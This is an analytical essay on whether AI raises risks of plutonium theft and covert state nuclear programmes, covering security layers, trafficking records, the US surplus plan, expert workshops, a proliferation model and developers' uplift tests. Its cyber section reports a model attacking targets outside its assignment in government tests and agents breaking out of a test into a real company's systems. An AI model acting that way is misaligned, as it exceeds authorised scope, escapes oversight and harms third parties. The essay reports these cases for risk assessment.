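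Disposal is the last step in the chain, and it is going badly. In an agreement finalised in 2010, Russia and the United States each promised to get rid of a large amount of plutonium from their weapons programmes. Russia suspended its part in 2016 and formally withdrew in October 2025. The United States, which had been diluting its surplus and burying it in New Mexico, stopped most of that work in May 2025. France has said it will use plutonium from its retired weapons to make new ones as necessary. Britain, which has the largest civilian stock, still plans to turn its plutonium into a stable solid form and bury it deep underground. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible, says in *Sellafield plutonium gloveboxes pass the test* that it is still researching how best to make the solid form.

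The amount of plutonium that needs guarding is slowly increasing, and most of it will need guarding for decades. AI plays no part in this trend, but a tool that made theft easier would matter more with more plutonium in storage.

### Layered defence

Nuclear sites rely on two principles, which the Frontier Model Forum outlines in its account of the workshops. Under the graded approach, the most dangerous material gets the most protection, and the categories are an example of this. Under defence in depth, an intruder has to overcome several independent layers, physical and digital, so that no single failure gives access to the material. The outer layers only have to detect an intruder and then delay him for longer than the response force takes to arrive.

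If the layers are independent, a thief's chance of getting past all of them is the product of his chances of getting past each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that he has a one-in-ten chance against each of three layers. His chance of getting past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, the value of *m* at the starting point of the simple model of barriers. Doubling his chance against one layer would double the total to 0.002, while doubling it against all three would raise the total eightfold, to 0.008.

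A new tool therefore does the most damage when it helps an attacker against every layer of security at once. Understanding a whole site much better comes closer to this than having a better tool for one technical job. So although information alone does not get anyone past a guard, security planners have reason to worry about AI as a source of general information.

The response force is another layer of security, and it depends on practice. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's index lists 50 countries and areas with nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material. In 33 of them, guards at nuclear sites hold joint exercises with outside police or military units, and in 21 they do so every year. The index mostly measures rules and commitments, so it is a better guide to what a government requires than to how well a particular site would perform.

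### What the trafficking records show

The IAEA keeps a database of incidents, voluntarily reported by governments, in which radioactive material escaped control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, about 140 a year. Only 359 of them, nearly 8%, had a likely link to trafficking or malicious use. The incidents range from attempted sales to scrap metal with traces of radioactivity, and the lost or stolen items are mostly industrial and medical sources, which cannot sustain a chain reaction.

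In an IAEA analysis of the data up to 2023, only 14% of incidents involved nuclear material, which includes natural uranium and thorium, and such incidents were becoming less common. Of the 3,686 incidents in the database by the end of 2019, 290 involved trafficking or malicious intent. Of those 290, 12 concerned enriched uranium and only two concerned plutonium, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*.

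The trend looks roughly flat. The 290 cases up to 2019 average about eleven a year, as do the 69 that governments have added since. The comparison is shaky because governments sometimes report incidents years later. The database gained 236 incidents in 2025, and experts attribute the increase to such late reports, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية* (2026).

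The database records two plutonium cases in 27 years, which suggests that there is no regular trade in plutonium that a person with good information could join. This is reassuring, but the database includes only thefts and sales that somebody noticed and chose to report, and the most competent thief would be the least likely to appear in it. It also doesn't show how many people tried and failed, so nobody can calculate *m* from it.

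### The American surplus

The United States is considering offering nearly 20 t of surplus plutonium, or almost 2,500 significant quantities, to private reactor companies. This change to the chain of custody is unrelated to AI capabilities but may affect *m* more than anything a chatbot can do.

The plan began with an executive order of May 2025, in which President Trump told the Department of Energy to stop diluting and burying the surplus, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina, and find a way to use it as fuel. The department invited applications in October 2025 and was due to choose companies by the end of that year, as Wilkins (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman*. In May 2026 it chose Oklo, Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. Negotiations with the five companies began on 27 May and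 were continuing in late June, according to the US Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Seeks to Transform Surplus Plutonium into Nuclear Fuel* (2026). By early October 2026 there was no public sign that any company had received an allocation.

(Wilkins's headline refers to the chief executive of OpenAI, who has backed Oklo and used to chair it.)

The case for the plan is mostly economic. New types of reactor need fuel that is hard to buy, partly because Russia was the main supplier of the enriched uranium until it invaded Ukraine. Oklo's chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, calls fuel supply "a key throttle" on the development of advanced reactors (Nilsen, 2026, *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium*). The department describes the surplus plutonium as a multi-billion-dollar liability that could become an asset, and it would make the companies pay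 to design, build, run and dismantle the plants that process it.

There is also a security argument for using the plutonium as reactor fuel. Oklo and its European partner newcleo call this "disposition through use" (BIC Magazine, *Oklo selected by DOE for advanced negotiations under Surplus Plutonium Utilization Program*). A reactor consumes part of the plutonium and leaves the rest in intensely radioactive used fuel, while burial destroys none of it. If the companies did this quickly and under tight control, there would be less separated plutonium to guard.

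The critics doubt that it would be quick or tightly controlled. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Don Beyer and John Garamendi wrote in September 2025 that handing the material to private industry would raise the risk of proliferation, "including to rogue states or terrorists". They added that the United States could hardly discourage other countries from using plutonium as a civilian fuel while doing so itself. The second point seems to me harder to answer, because even if guards protected every American shipment perfectly, the American example could still lead to more separated plutonium in countries that guard it less well.

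In 2018, the first Trump administration cancelled an earlier plant for turning surplus plutonium into reactor fuel. Its expected cost had reached almost $48 billion and its completion had slipped to the 2040s, according to a Bloomberg report published in Bulgarian by Investor.bg, *САЩ ще дават плутоний от ядрени оръжия за гориво на нови АЕЦ*. In the same report, Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the safest course is to bury the plutonium deep underground. The United States also has no mixed-oxide reactors to burn such fuel, as Kovac (2026) points out in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*. If the fuel plants were ready before the reactors, or if a company went bankrupt in between, the plutonium would stay in storage under a new owner.

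Much depends on supervision, which the department promises will be strict and independent. Applicants have to submit detailed plans for the security, transport and storage of the material. But the department would authorise the processing plants while also promoting the programme. In 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative cut its score for American nuclear security from 76 to 66 out of 100, the largest fall for any country since it began scoring, according to *미·러 핵 안보 급격히 악화…북한·이란 최하위권* by the South Korean broadcaster SBS News. The initiative lowered the score mainly because it thinks the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has lost some of its political independence. The lower score does not mean that any particular store has become less secure, but it does make the department's promise of independent oversight harder to trust.

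A lawsuit may come before any delivery. On 8 September 2026 the South Carolina Environmental Law Project demanded a public environmental review of the plan in a letter to the Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the groups say that federal law requires such a review.

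The plan probably raises the risk until the plutonium has been made into fuel and used, because more organisations would hold the material and it would move more often. Whether it lowers the risk after that depends on reactors that do not exist yet. The fair comparison is with burial, which also involves handling and moving plutonium, rather than with leaving the material where it is. Neither the plan nor burial would let an untrained individual obtain plutonium.

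### The 2025 workshops

The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and the Frontier Model Forum brought nuclear security experts together with AI industry representatives in the second half of 2025. The Forum paid for the series, and Case Lackner and Kara describe their paper on it as independent research. The organisers held two virtual meetings, in July and October, and consulted individual experts and groups. In its own account, the Forum also mentions in-person workshops. Neither organisation published the names or number of participants.

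The organisers asked which AI abilities would most help someone planning to steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility, how this risk differs from risks to other infrastructure, and which countermeasures would work best and who could apply them. They considered only the worst outcomes, which for theft meant Category I material. They left out weapon design, partly because discussing it would have required secret information. They also left out the security of AI systems that nuclear plants use.

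The experts were most concerned that AI could collect large amounts of scattered public information and draw useful conclusions from it. Civilian nuclear power is a fairly open industry. Operators publish documents when they apply for licences, assess environmental effects or go to court, and the public has good reasons to want these documents. Until now their quantity and technical detail have given some protection, because few people could make sense of them without help. Case Lackner and Kara think AI might weaken this protection, even against less capable adversaries.

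But the participants generally expected AI to speed up and improve what attackers could already do, and did not foresee entirely new kinds of attack. The Forum uses the word "accelerant" for this. The participants also thought an attacker would probably still need to physically enter the most sensitive facilities. Some also questioned how much of the effect was new.

Case Lackner and Kara think the nuclear side has to do most of the work of responding. AI developers cannot foresee every misuse involving a facility whose security arrangements are secret. Even good model protections have limited reach, because anyone can download an open-weight model and disable them, and some developers may not build them at all. Regulators and operators therefore have to assume that an adversary has capable AI and design their security accordingly. The paper recommends regular informal contact between AI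 and nuclear security professionals, since few people currently know both fields, and warns against treating nuclear security as a fixed checklist.

The Forum lists steps developers could take, such as leaving certain information out of a model's training data or using classifiers to flag worrying conversations. It also suggests that it may be better to focus on testing the security of facilities than on testing AI models. This follows from the view that getting the material is the main obstacle, though it also suits the Forum's members.

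Case Lackner and Kara want governments to discuss how much information about nuclear facilities they should release. They call for a balance but don't say where it lies. The environmental groups in South Carolina want the American government to release more, so that the public can judge whether the surplus plan is safe. Both requests are reasonable, but the balance is hard to strike because secrecy that would deny some information to an adversary with an AI model would also deny it to neighbours, journalists and independent engineers, who sometimes find problems that an operator has missed.

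### How much weight the experts' view can bear

The workshops produced hypotheses but did not test them by giving two groups the same task, one with AI and one without, and comparing the results. The published accounts contain no probabilities, no estimates of time saved and no count of the participants who disagreed with the general view. When Case Lackner and Kara write that AI "might significantly increase" an adversary's abilities, they are reporting a considered opinion about an effect that no one in the discussion had measured.

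Expert opinions are useful because people who have spent their careers protecting nuclear sites know which parts of an attack have been difficult in the past, and AI developers know what their models can do. But judging what AI will change requires both kinds of knowledge. A security expert may overestimate a model after seeing an impressive demonstration, and a developer may not know whether a fluent answer about security would be useful in practice. Discussion can correct some of these mistakes, but it can also spread them to other participants.

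The central finding contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that AI gathers and combines public information faster than people do. Anyone who has used a recent model for research will find this easy to believe, and researchers could test it on harmless subjects. The second is that faster gathering makes the theft of plutonium more likely. This is much less certain, because the guards, barriers and response force stay the same however quickly the attacker gathers information. In the example with three layers, a thief who prepares in a week instead of a year still has a 0.001 chance of success unless the information also helps him get past a layer.

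Testing the second claim directly would be very hard. Researchers could have teams with and without AI plan a theft from an invented facility and ask security professionals to judge the results, but this would measure the quality of the plans on paper, not whether anyone could carry them out. A realistic exercise would require details that governments keep secret for good reason, and publishing a positive result could do harm. In describing its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Forum says it releases material on this subject only after careful review by experts. That is sensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether nobody has found an effect or somebody has found one and not published it.

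Doubts that AI offers anything new are just as untested. The experts who said that older software could already search large collections of data were right, but a modern model can also explain what it finds to an untrained reader. Such explanations probably matter more to a non-expert than to a professional. The workshops did not establish how large that difference is.

### The cyber results of 2026

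Experts at the workshops raised concerns about models' ability to write code for cyber attacks, but they ranked information gathering first. They might rank the two differently now, because AI has become much better at breaking into computer systems since the last of the two virtual meetings, in October 2025.

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in the company's risk framework. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version on simulated networks, with OpenAI's classifiers for cyber misuse switched off. The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that in 29.2% of runs, without being asked, the model completed an attack through a software supplier on targets outside its assignment. An earlier OpenAI model,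 GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

A simulated network is a poor stand-in for a guarded plutonium store. In these tests, a model succeeds when it reaches a certain machine or file. Test networks often have no live defenders, or have defenders who are less suspicious than real ones. Nuclear facilities also keep critical control systems disconnected from outside networks, and much of their equipment is not found in ordinary offices. The most important difference is that plutonium is a physical object. Even a model that broke into every computer in a test would not have shown that it could get plutonium past locked doors and armed guards. A digital fault at a real site would probably bring more guards.

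Some of the evidence comes from a real incident rather than simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of a cyber test and into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI, later investigated the incident. The breach shows that such systems can defeat a working company's defences, but a technology company that operates online is a much easier target than a nuclear site.

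The results matter for nuclear security because modern sites use computers for accounting and for parts of their physical protection. If AI weakens the digital layers, sites have to rely more on the physical ones. In the three-layer example, better cyber capability seems to help with one layer, which raises *m* without coming close to removing the barrier, if the layers are as independent as their designers intended. Operators can check whether they are, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls a yearly assessment the bare minimum after the Hugging Face incident. Only 12 of the 50 countries and areas it covers require one. Others may do assessments voluntarily, but even a yearly check is slow compared with the pace of AI progress. OpenAI first treated a newly launched model as "High" in cyber capability, one level below Critical, in February 2026, and reached Critical about seven months later.

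## A mathematical model of AI and undetected state programmes

Guards and response forces exist to stop thieves, but a government that can build its own plants has no need to steal plutonium. Its main worry may be that other governments will find the plants before it has a weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, David Allison of Yale University and Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute use a mathematical model to examine whether AI could make discovery less likely. The model concerns states, and its numbers are not estimates of what a non-expert could do.

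The article won a Best Paper award from the Society for Risk Analysis (Herzog 2025, *CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award*). It presents the model as a way to structure the argument, without claiming that it predicts anything.

### Concealment against detection

The model has two indices. *P*(*t*) measures how far technology helps a state run a secret weapons programme in year *t*, and *D*(*t*) measures how far technology helps inspectors and intelligence agencies find one. Neither has a unit. The difference between them is the Relative Advantage Index:

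RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*).

A negative index means detection is ahead. Allison and Herzog think most experts believe detection has a clear lead today, so they start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, which gives an index of −30.

*P* follows a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and flattens as it nears a ceiling:

*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*)).

Here *g* is the growth rate, and the ceiling of 120 represents physical limits that advice cannot remove. *D* rises in steps because governments have tended to improve monitoring only after a crisis. For example, the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991 led to an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. In the standard case, *D* rises by five points in year 3 and four in year 7.

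Another formula turns the index into a chance of detection:

probability of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI)).

The 0.1 is the minimum probability of detection, because monitoring is assumed always to have some chance of uncovering a programme. A ten-point gap between detection and concealment is enough to bring the probability close to its maximum or minimum. Detection is about 98% likely when detection is ten points ahead and about 12% likely when concealment is ten points ahead.

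The last step multiplies the rate of secret attempts by the chance that an attempt stays hidden, and adds up the result over ten years:

*R*(10) = ∫₀¹⁰ *λ*(*t*) × [1 − probability of detection at *t*] d*t*.

The rate *λ* is 0.05 attempts a year for the whole world, or one every twenty years. *R*(10) is therefore the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade. If attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*R*(10)). The paper acknowledges that real attempts are not independent, because one country's programme can frighten its neighbours into starting their own.

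### The baseline

In the slowest scenario, "Limited AI", language models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. The growth rate is 0.23, which corresponds to a doubling time of about three years before the ceiling starts to matter. By then detection has had its first upgrade and stands at 55, so concealment catches up when

120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23*t*)) = 55, which gives *t* ≈ 6.3 years.

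The upgrade in year 7 is too small to restore the lead. The published result is an expected 0.17 undetected attempts in ten years, or a 16% chance of at least one.

Almost all of the 0.17 comes from the years after concealment takes the lead. From then on, nearly 90% of attempts stay hidden, so each year adds about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. About 3.7 years of the decade remain at that point, and 3.7 × 0.045 is 0.17. The model's result therefore depends almost entirely on when concealment takes the lead.

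### Faster AI and better detection

"Disruptive AI" has a doubling time of 25 months, the time between OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and its o3 model in 2025. "Transformative AI" has a doubling time of seven months. Allison and Herzog run each scenario again with a "moonshot", an early and expensive effort to improve detection. *D* then gains 12 points in year 1 and 10 points in each of years 3 and 6, and better use of sensors makes detection respond more sharply to the index.

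Expected undetected attempts in ten years, as published:

| Scenario | Standard detection | Early investment | More states tempted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Early investment removes 98% of the risk in the slowest scenario, about half in the middle one and almost none in the fastest. The results differ because of when the crossover happens. By the article's formulas, early investment delays it from 6.3 years to 10.3 in the slowest scenario and from 4.4 to 7.2 in the middle one. In the fastest, the delay is only about four months, from 1.1 years to 1.4.

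The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because the new crossover falls just after the ten years end. The paper's curve for *P* keeps rising past 82, the level of detection after all three upgrades, although the paper implies that the crossover never comes. Another upgrade would delay the crossover again, so the investment would have to continue.

They also argue that when growth is steep, making an upgrade two years earlier helps more than doubling its size. This holds in the fastest scenario, though bringing the first standard upgrade forward delays the crossover by only about seven weeks. In the middle scenario, under the formulas, doubling the size of the first upgrade delays the crossover by half a year, while bringing it forward has no effect because it already arrives before the crossover.

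### When easier concealment tempts more states

Many countries with advanced civilian nuclear industries could probably build a weapon and have put off deciding whether to. Political scientists call this hedging. If hiding became easy, some of these governments might start a secret programme, so the authors let the rate of attempts rise with the index:

*λ*(*t*) = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (RAI − 40)))].

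The rate is capped at 0.2 a year, four times its starting value. The cap is meant to represent two or three states that are currently deterred. The rate doubles when concealment leads by about 33 points (the article gives about 45, which does not fit the formula).

This makes no difference with Limited AI, because concealment never gets far enough ahead. With Transformative AI, the expected number of undetected attempts rises from 0.40 to 1.44, and the chance of at least one rises from 33% to 76%. Early investment now has a noticeable effect, reducing the expected number from 1.44 to 0.90, mainly by keeping the gap smaller so that fewer governments are tempted. Hardly any of the reduction comes from catching more programmes, because the chance of detection is at or near its floor for most of the decade with or without the investment. The effect on governments depends on their knowing roughly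 how large the gap is, and they might not.

Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI improves this quickly, governments would do better to control the spread of the technology, through measures such as export controls, and to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb, through measures such as security assurances. Herzog has since put more emphasis on AI companies. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that companies' decisions about whether and how to release advanced models can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction.

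### What the results depend on

The authors chose inputs that seemed plausible, but nobody has measured them. They give three reasons for the rate of 0.05 attempts a year. First, they say it reproduces the IAEA's assessments of a detection probability of about 90%, which is puzzling because the rate does not appear in their formula for detection. Second, they suppose that each of about ten advanced states has a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme in any year, which adds up to 0.05. Third, they count the secret programmes that came to light between 1991 and 2024. There were four in 34 years, or about 0.12 a year, and leaving out the two that began before 1991 gives 0.06. This count cannot include programmes that nobody found, which are the ones the model is about. The choice of rate matters because *R*(10) is proportional to it when the rate is constant. At 0.12 a year, the baseline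 would be about 0.40 instead of 0.17.

The inputs also cap the model's result. With 0.05 attempts a year and a 10% floor, *R*(10) cannot exceed 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45 unless more states are tempted to try. The transformative AI scenario is close to this cap at 0.40, and a doubling time of three months would raise it only to about 0.43. The modest gap between 0.26 and 0.40 is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous very fast AI progress would be.

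The ceiling on *P* may be the most important assumption. Allison and Herzog tried values from 100 to 140, all far above the present level of detection, so concealment eventually overtakes detection unless detection keeps improving by large amounts. With a ceiling of 50, concealment would never overtake detection. A sceptic could defend a low ceiling by citing the article's own point that plants for making fissile material are large and give off detectable signs, while the final work on a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. If AI helps mostly with the final work, inspectors could still find the plants.

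Two other simplifications affect the estimated risk in opposite directions. The model probably overstates the risk by giving an attempt a single chance of being detected, set by the balance of technology at that moment, whereas a real programme runs for years and gives inspectors many chances. But the formula also makes detection practically certain at the starting index of −30, even though Iraq's programme largely escaped the inspectors before 1991. The formula was meant to match the IAEA's aim of detecting about 90% of significant diversions of material. If detection today is only 90% likely, the model understates the risk in the early years.

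The model also has no term for failure. It counts an undetected attempt as a success even if the programme never produces a weapon.

Equation 2 in the article, an earlier version of the detection formula, almost certainly has a misprinted sign. Its sign is the opposite of the one in Equation 5, the version given above, so it makes detection more likely as concealment improves, which contradicts the text. It would also give a baseline of about 0.32 and make fast AI progress safer than slow progress. Equation 5 gives a baseline of about 0.16, close to the published 0.17. For the faster scenarios it gives 0.25 and 0.40, which also fit the published figures, but for the worst case it gives 1.34 instead of the published 1.44.

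The authors make a more consequential error when they write that raising the floor from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. In their formula, this change lowers the share of attempts that stay hidden from 90% to 85% at most, which reduces the risk by about 6%. Halving the risk would take a floor of 55%. The model therefore supports their advice to prioritise raising the floor much less than they suggest.

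### Do new technologies speed up state programmes?

The model assumes that better technology leads to a better programme. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, doubts this. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he expects new technologies to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons.

He divides the process into four stages. A government has to gain access to a technology, put it to use, reorganise its programme around it, and cope with other governments' responses. It can fail at any stage. It may lack tacit knowledge or a strong industrial base, or the programme may be badly run. Some governments don't want a weapon enough. Sweden, Switzerland and Japan, among others, looked into nuclear weapons and went no further.

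Montgomery's main case is A. Q. Khan's network, which sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The buyers did not succeed easily, even though they were getting equipment and plans made for the purpose. Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a design that its European owners had already abandoned, and nobody came with them to explain the designers' choices. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete the design, against an average of two for countries that developed their own. The comparison is loose because the designs were not equally difficult. Khan said that Iran and Libya lacked the necessary infrastructure and trained people.

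The network also made its customers easier to watch. They were all buying similar equipment, so American and British intelligence learned what to look for, and by 2000 they knew about the shipments to Libya. Governments then tightened export controls. North Korea did better than the other customers because it chose a better design and soon made the parts itself. Even so, its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's uranium technology did not bring that test forward.

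Montgomery reasons that if purpose-built nuclear technology slowed programmes down, general-purpose technology is unlikely to speed them up. This is a fair warning against assuming that access to technology leads to success, but it applies only partly to AI. Khan's customers had nobody to explain the plans to them, and a language model might do so. A downloaded model also leaves no trail of shipments. Poor management and weak motivation would presumably hold a programme back as much as before. Montgomery's essay treats AI mostly as a tool for finding programmes and does not discuss language models.

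Allison and Herzog reply to him that most states probably already have people skilled in using AI, because commercial AI is so widespread. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone racers became the core of the military's drone operations. They also expect AI to spread and improve faster than earlier technologies, and to pass on some of the tacit knowledge that used to require an experienced teacher.

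The comparison with Ukraine is less helpful than it seems, because the drone racers had spent years flying real drones, the kind of practice Montgomery thinks matters, while someone who is good at using a chatbot has not practised any part of a weapons programme. The claim about tacit knowledge is more important, but the article does not test it.

The two sides also consider different countries. The rate of 0.05 attempts is based on about ten states that already understand how to produce fissile material. They could easily use AI, but they need its knowledge least. Montgomery's examples are mostly countries that badly needed help but could not make good use of it. AI would probably make the most difference to a state in between, with competent engineers but gaps in its experience, and neither side says much about such a state.

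Other specialists are cautious. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2026) drew on a one-year technical study covering the next five to ten years. They conclude that AI has not yet revolutionised the spread of weapons of mass destruction, though they want policymakers to watch it closely. *Technology and the Bomb* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace panel held in March with Matthew Bunn and a former senior CIA official, treated it as an open question whether new technologies will make it easier for states to build the bomb.

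### AI as an aid to detection

In the model, AI raises *P* year by year, but detection gains the same nine points whether AI progress is slow or very fast. That is a strong assumption, because inspectors can use AI too. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describes how the IAEA already uses machine learning to search satellite images, scientific publications and other open sources for signs of undeclared activities. The organisation preparing for the treaty to ban nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes.

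The results so far are mixed. Montgomery describes an American pilot project that searched news articles for signs of secret programmes and missed risks that were already known. He thinks inspectors will need systems built for their purposes, and that they may be reluctant to trust a result they can't explain. Being unable to explain a result is a serious problem when it is the basis for accusing a government. Thermal satellite imaging has shown some promise, but states take care to hide their work, and software still struggles to detect nuclear sites without human help. AI can also produce fake satellite images and documents, which might help hide a programme or waste inspectors' time on false leads.

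The fastest scenario would look quite different if detection improved with AI. *P* gets close to 120 within about four years, so *D* would have to gain about 70 points in that time to stay level, more than twice what the early investment provides over six years. Better software alone seems unlikely to achieve this, since inspectors also need access to sites, which only governments can grant. But even a partial improvement would reduce the number of states tempted to try, and in the model that number accounts for most of the risk when AI progress is fast.

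Governments' behaviour gives some support to the assumption of slow, stepwise progress. The IAEA's inspection department held a workshop on AI in January 2025, and the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) describes the department as still exploring how to use the technology. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* criticises members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for once again sidelining the use of new technology for detection at their 2025 preparatory meeting. The agency cannot adopt a new tool as quickly as a company releases a model, because it has to validate the tool first and member states may object on grounds of sovereignty or commercial secrecy.

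## Tests of nuclear assistance by AI developers

Allison and Herzog had to assume how much AI would help a weapons programme, because nobody had measured it. AI developers have tried to measure how much a particular model helps its user, which is a narrower question. They publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks at its release. Much of the public information about tests of nuclear assistance comes from OpenAI's system cards from 2024 and early 2025.

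### What each kind of test can show

The cheapest test is a set of knowledge questions, usually multiple choice. A developer can put the same questions to every new model and see whether the scores rise. OpenAI's main nuclear set has 222 questions, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, if the questions are a fair sample of the subject. That is precise enough to detect a large improvement. But the score doesn't measure uplift, because the test doesn't involve people using the answers or check what they could have found in a library.

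A model's own protections can distort its score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 60 biology questions about practical know-how, with an expert score of 80% as the warning level. Astra got 38 questions right (63.3%) and refused or only partly answered another 16. When OpenAI counted those 16 as correct, to be cautious, the score rose to 90%. Whether Astra was above or below the warning level therefore depended on how OpenAI treated those questions. Developers can partly avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version, which they train to answer even unsafe requests and do not release.

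Web access also makes test results harder to interpret. Deep research is an OpenAI tool that searches the internet and writes reports. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) treats an answer that the model finds online as contamination, because the company wants to know whether the model can solve the problem itself. But someone seeking a weapon would not care where a correct answer came from. Uplift depends on whether that person could have found the same page without help, which a question set cannot measure.

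Expert conversations are a form of red-teaming in which specialists question a model freely and somebody rates the results. Specialists can follow up a vague answer, notice a confident mistake and look for dangers that nobody thought to write a question about. The rating is a judgement that depends on who the specialists are and what they compare the answers with.

Of these tests, only a controlled trial measures uplift directly, by comparing randomly assigned groups with and without the AI model. Such trials are slow and expensive, and they need a task that volunteers can safely attempt.

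### OpenAI's test of o1

In 2024 OpenAI tested o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, for help with nuclear and radiological weapons. According to the o1 system card, nine experts held 42 conversations with the model. The final ratings were low for 32 conversations and medium for 10. Four of the 42 were initially rated high. OpenAI also gave the model the 222 knowledge questions. OpenAI used no classified information in these tests.

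OpenAI has since released much more capable models, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. The method is still worth examining because few developers have described a nuclear test in this much detail.

Forty-two conversations is a small sample. Suppose that each conversation has some fixed chance *p* of deserving a high rating, and that the conversations are independent. The largest *p* that would still produce no high ratings at least 5% of the time is given by

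(1 − *p*)^42 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.07.

So even a clean result is compatible with about one conversation in fourteen being highly concerning. The conversations were not really independent, though, because nine people held all of them, and each person tends to ask about the things they know. In the extreme case, where all of an expert's conversations tell us the same thing, the sample is nine and *p* could be as high as 0.28. The right figure is presumably somewhere between the two. (None of this is the chance that a user would succeed in building anything, which is far lower.)

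The ratings also depend on judgement. The four high ratings that were lowered would have made up nearly 10% of the total. There may have been good reasons to lower them, since a second look can show that an impressive answer was wrong. But the most reassuring result, that no conversation ended with a high rating, depends on that second look. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because under its rules at the time it could not release a model whose overall risk was still High with protections in place. However, a few worrying conversations would not by themselves have decided the overall level.

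Using experts to judge a risk that comes mainly from non-experts could bias the result in either direction. Specialists know what to ask and can spot errors, so they may get more out of a model than a beginner would, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is in a beginner's hands. But a specialist may rate an answer low because it contained nothing new to them, even if it would have saved a beginner months of reading. It's hard to say which effect was larger without knowing which users the raters had in mind.

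Without classified information, experts cannot check answers about the most closely guarded parts of the subject against the official record, so they may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible invention. The model could have been more or less capable on those parts than the ratings suggest.

OpenAI's overall rating for o1 is also not much help in judging nuclear risk, because at that time the company gave a single rating for all CBRN risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It rated o1 Medium because the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*.

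### What a comparison group adds

The o1 test had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of the 10 medium conversations contained help that the same people could have found in a library. A biology trial by Hong and colleagues (2026) shows how much a comparison group can matter. It asked 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and the rest with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

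About as many novices could do the work without AI (6.6%) as with it (5.2%). The estimated uplift is 5.2 − 6.6 = −1.4 percentage points, a difference of about one person in groups of this size. If the researchers had tested only the AI group, they might have reported that AI lets one novice in twenty do the work.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit from AI. With about 76 people in each group, the true effect could lie anywhere between a fall of roughly nine percentage points in the success rate and a rise of six, which would nearly double it. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The results suggest that these models did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers.

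The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has also tested AI models on a non-nuclear subject. It did not compare the models with a search engine, so its results cannot show uplift.

The biology result is not good evidence for or against AI being useful to someone building a nuclear weapon. The volunteers had a laboratory and materials, whereas getting fissile material is the main barrier to making a nuclear device. A biologist who fails can usually repeat the step easily and ask the model what went wrong, but someone with a small amount of stolen plutonium would have few chances to practise. This could make AI advice less useful, because there would be fewer occasions to use it, or more useful, because each mistake would waste scarce material.

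The models have also changed since mid-2025. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested an early version of Astra for OpenAI in 2026 and found the highest scores it had yet recorded on two sets of virology questions. Nobody has published a laboratory trial with models of that generation, so it is unclear whether better scores now lead to better laboratory work.

### Why there is no nuclear trial

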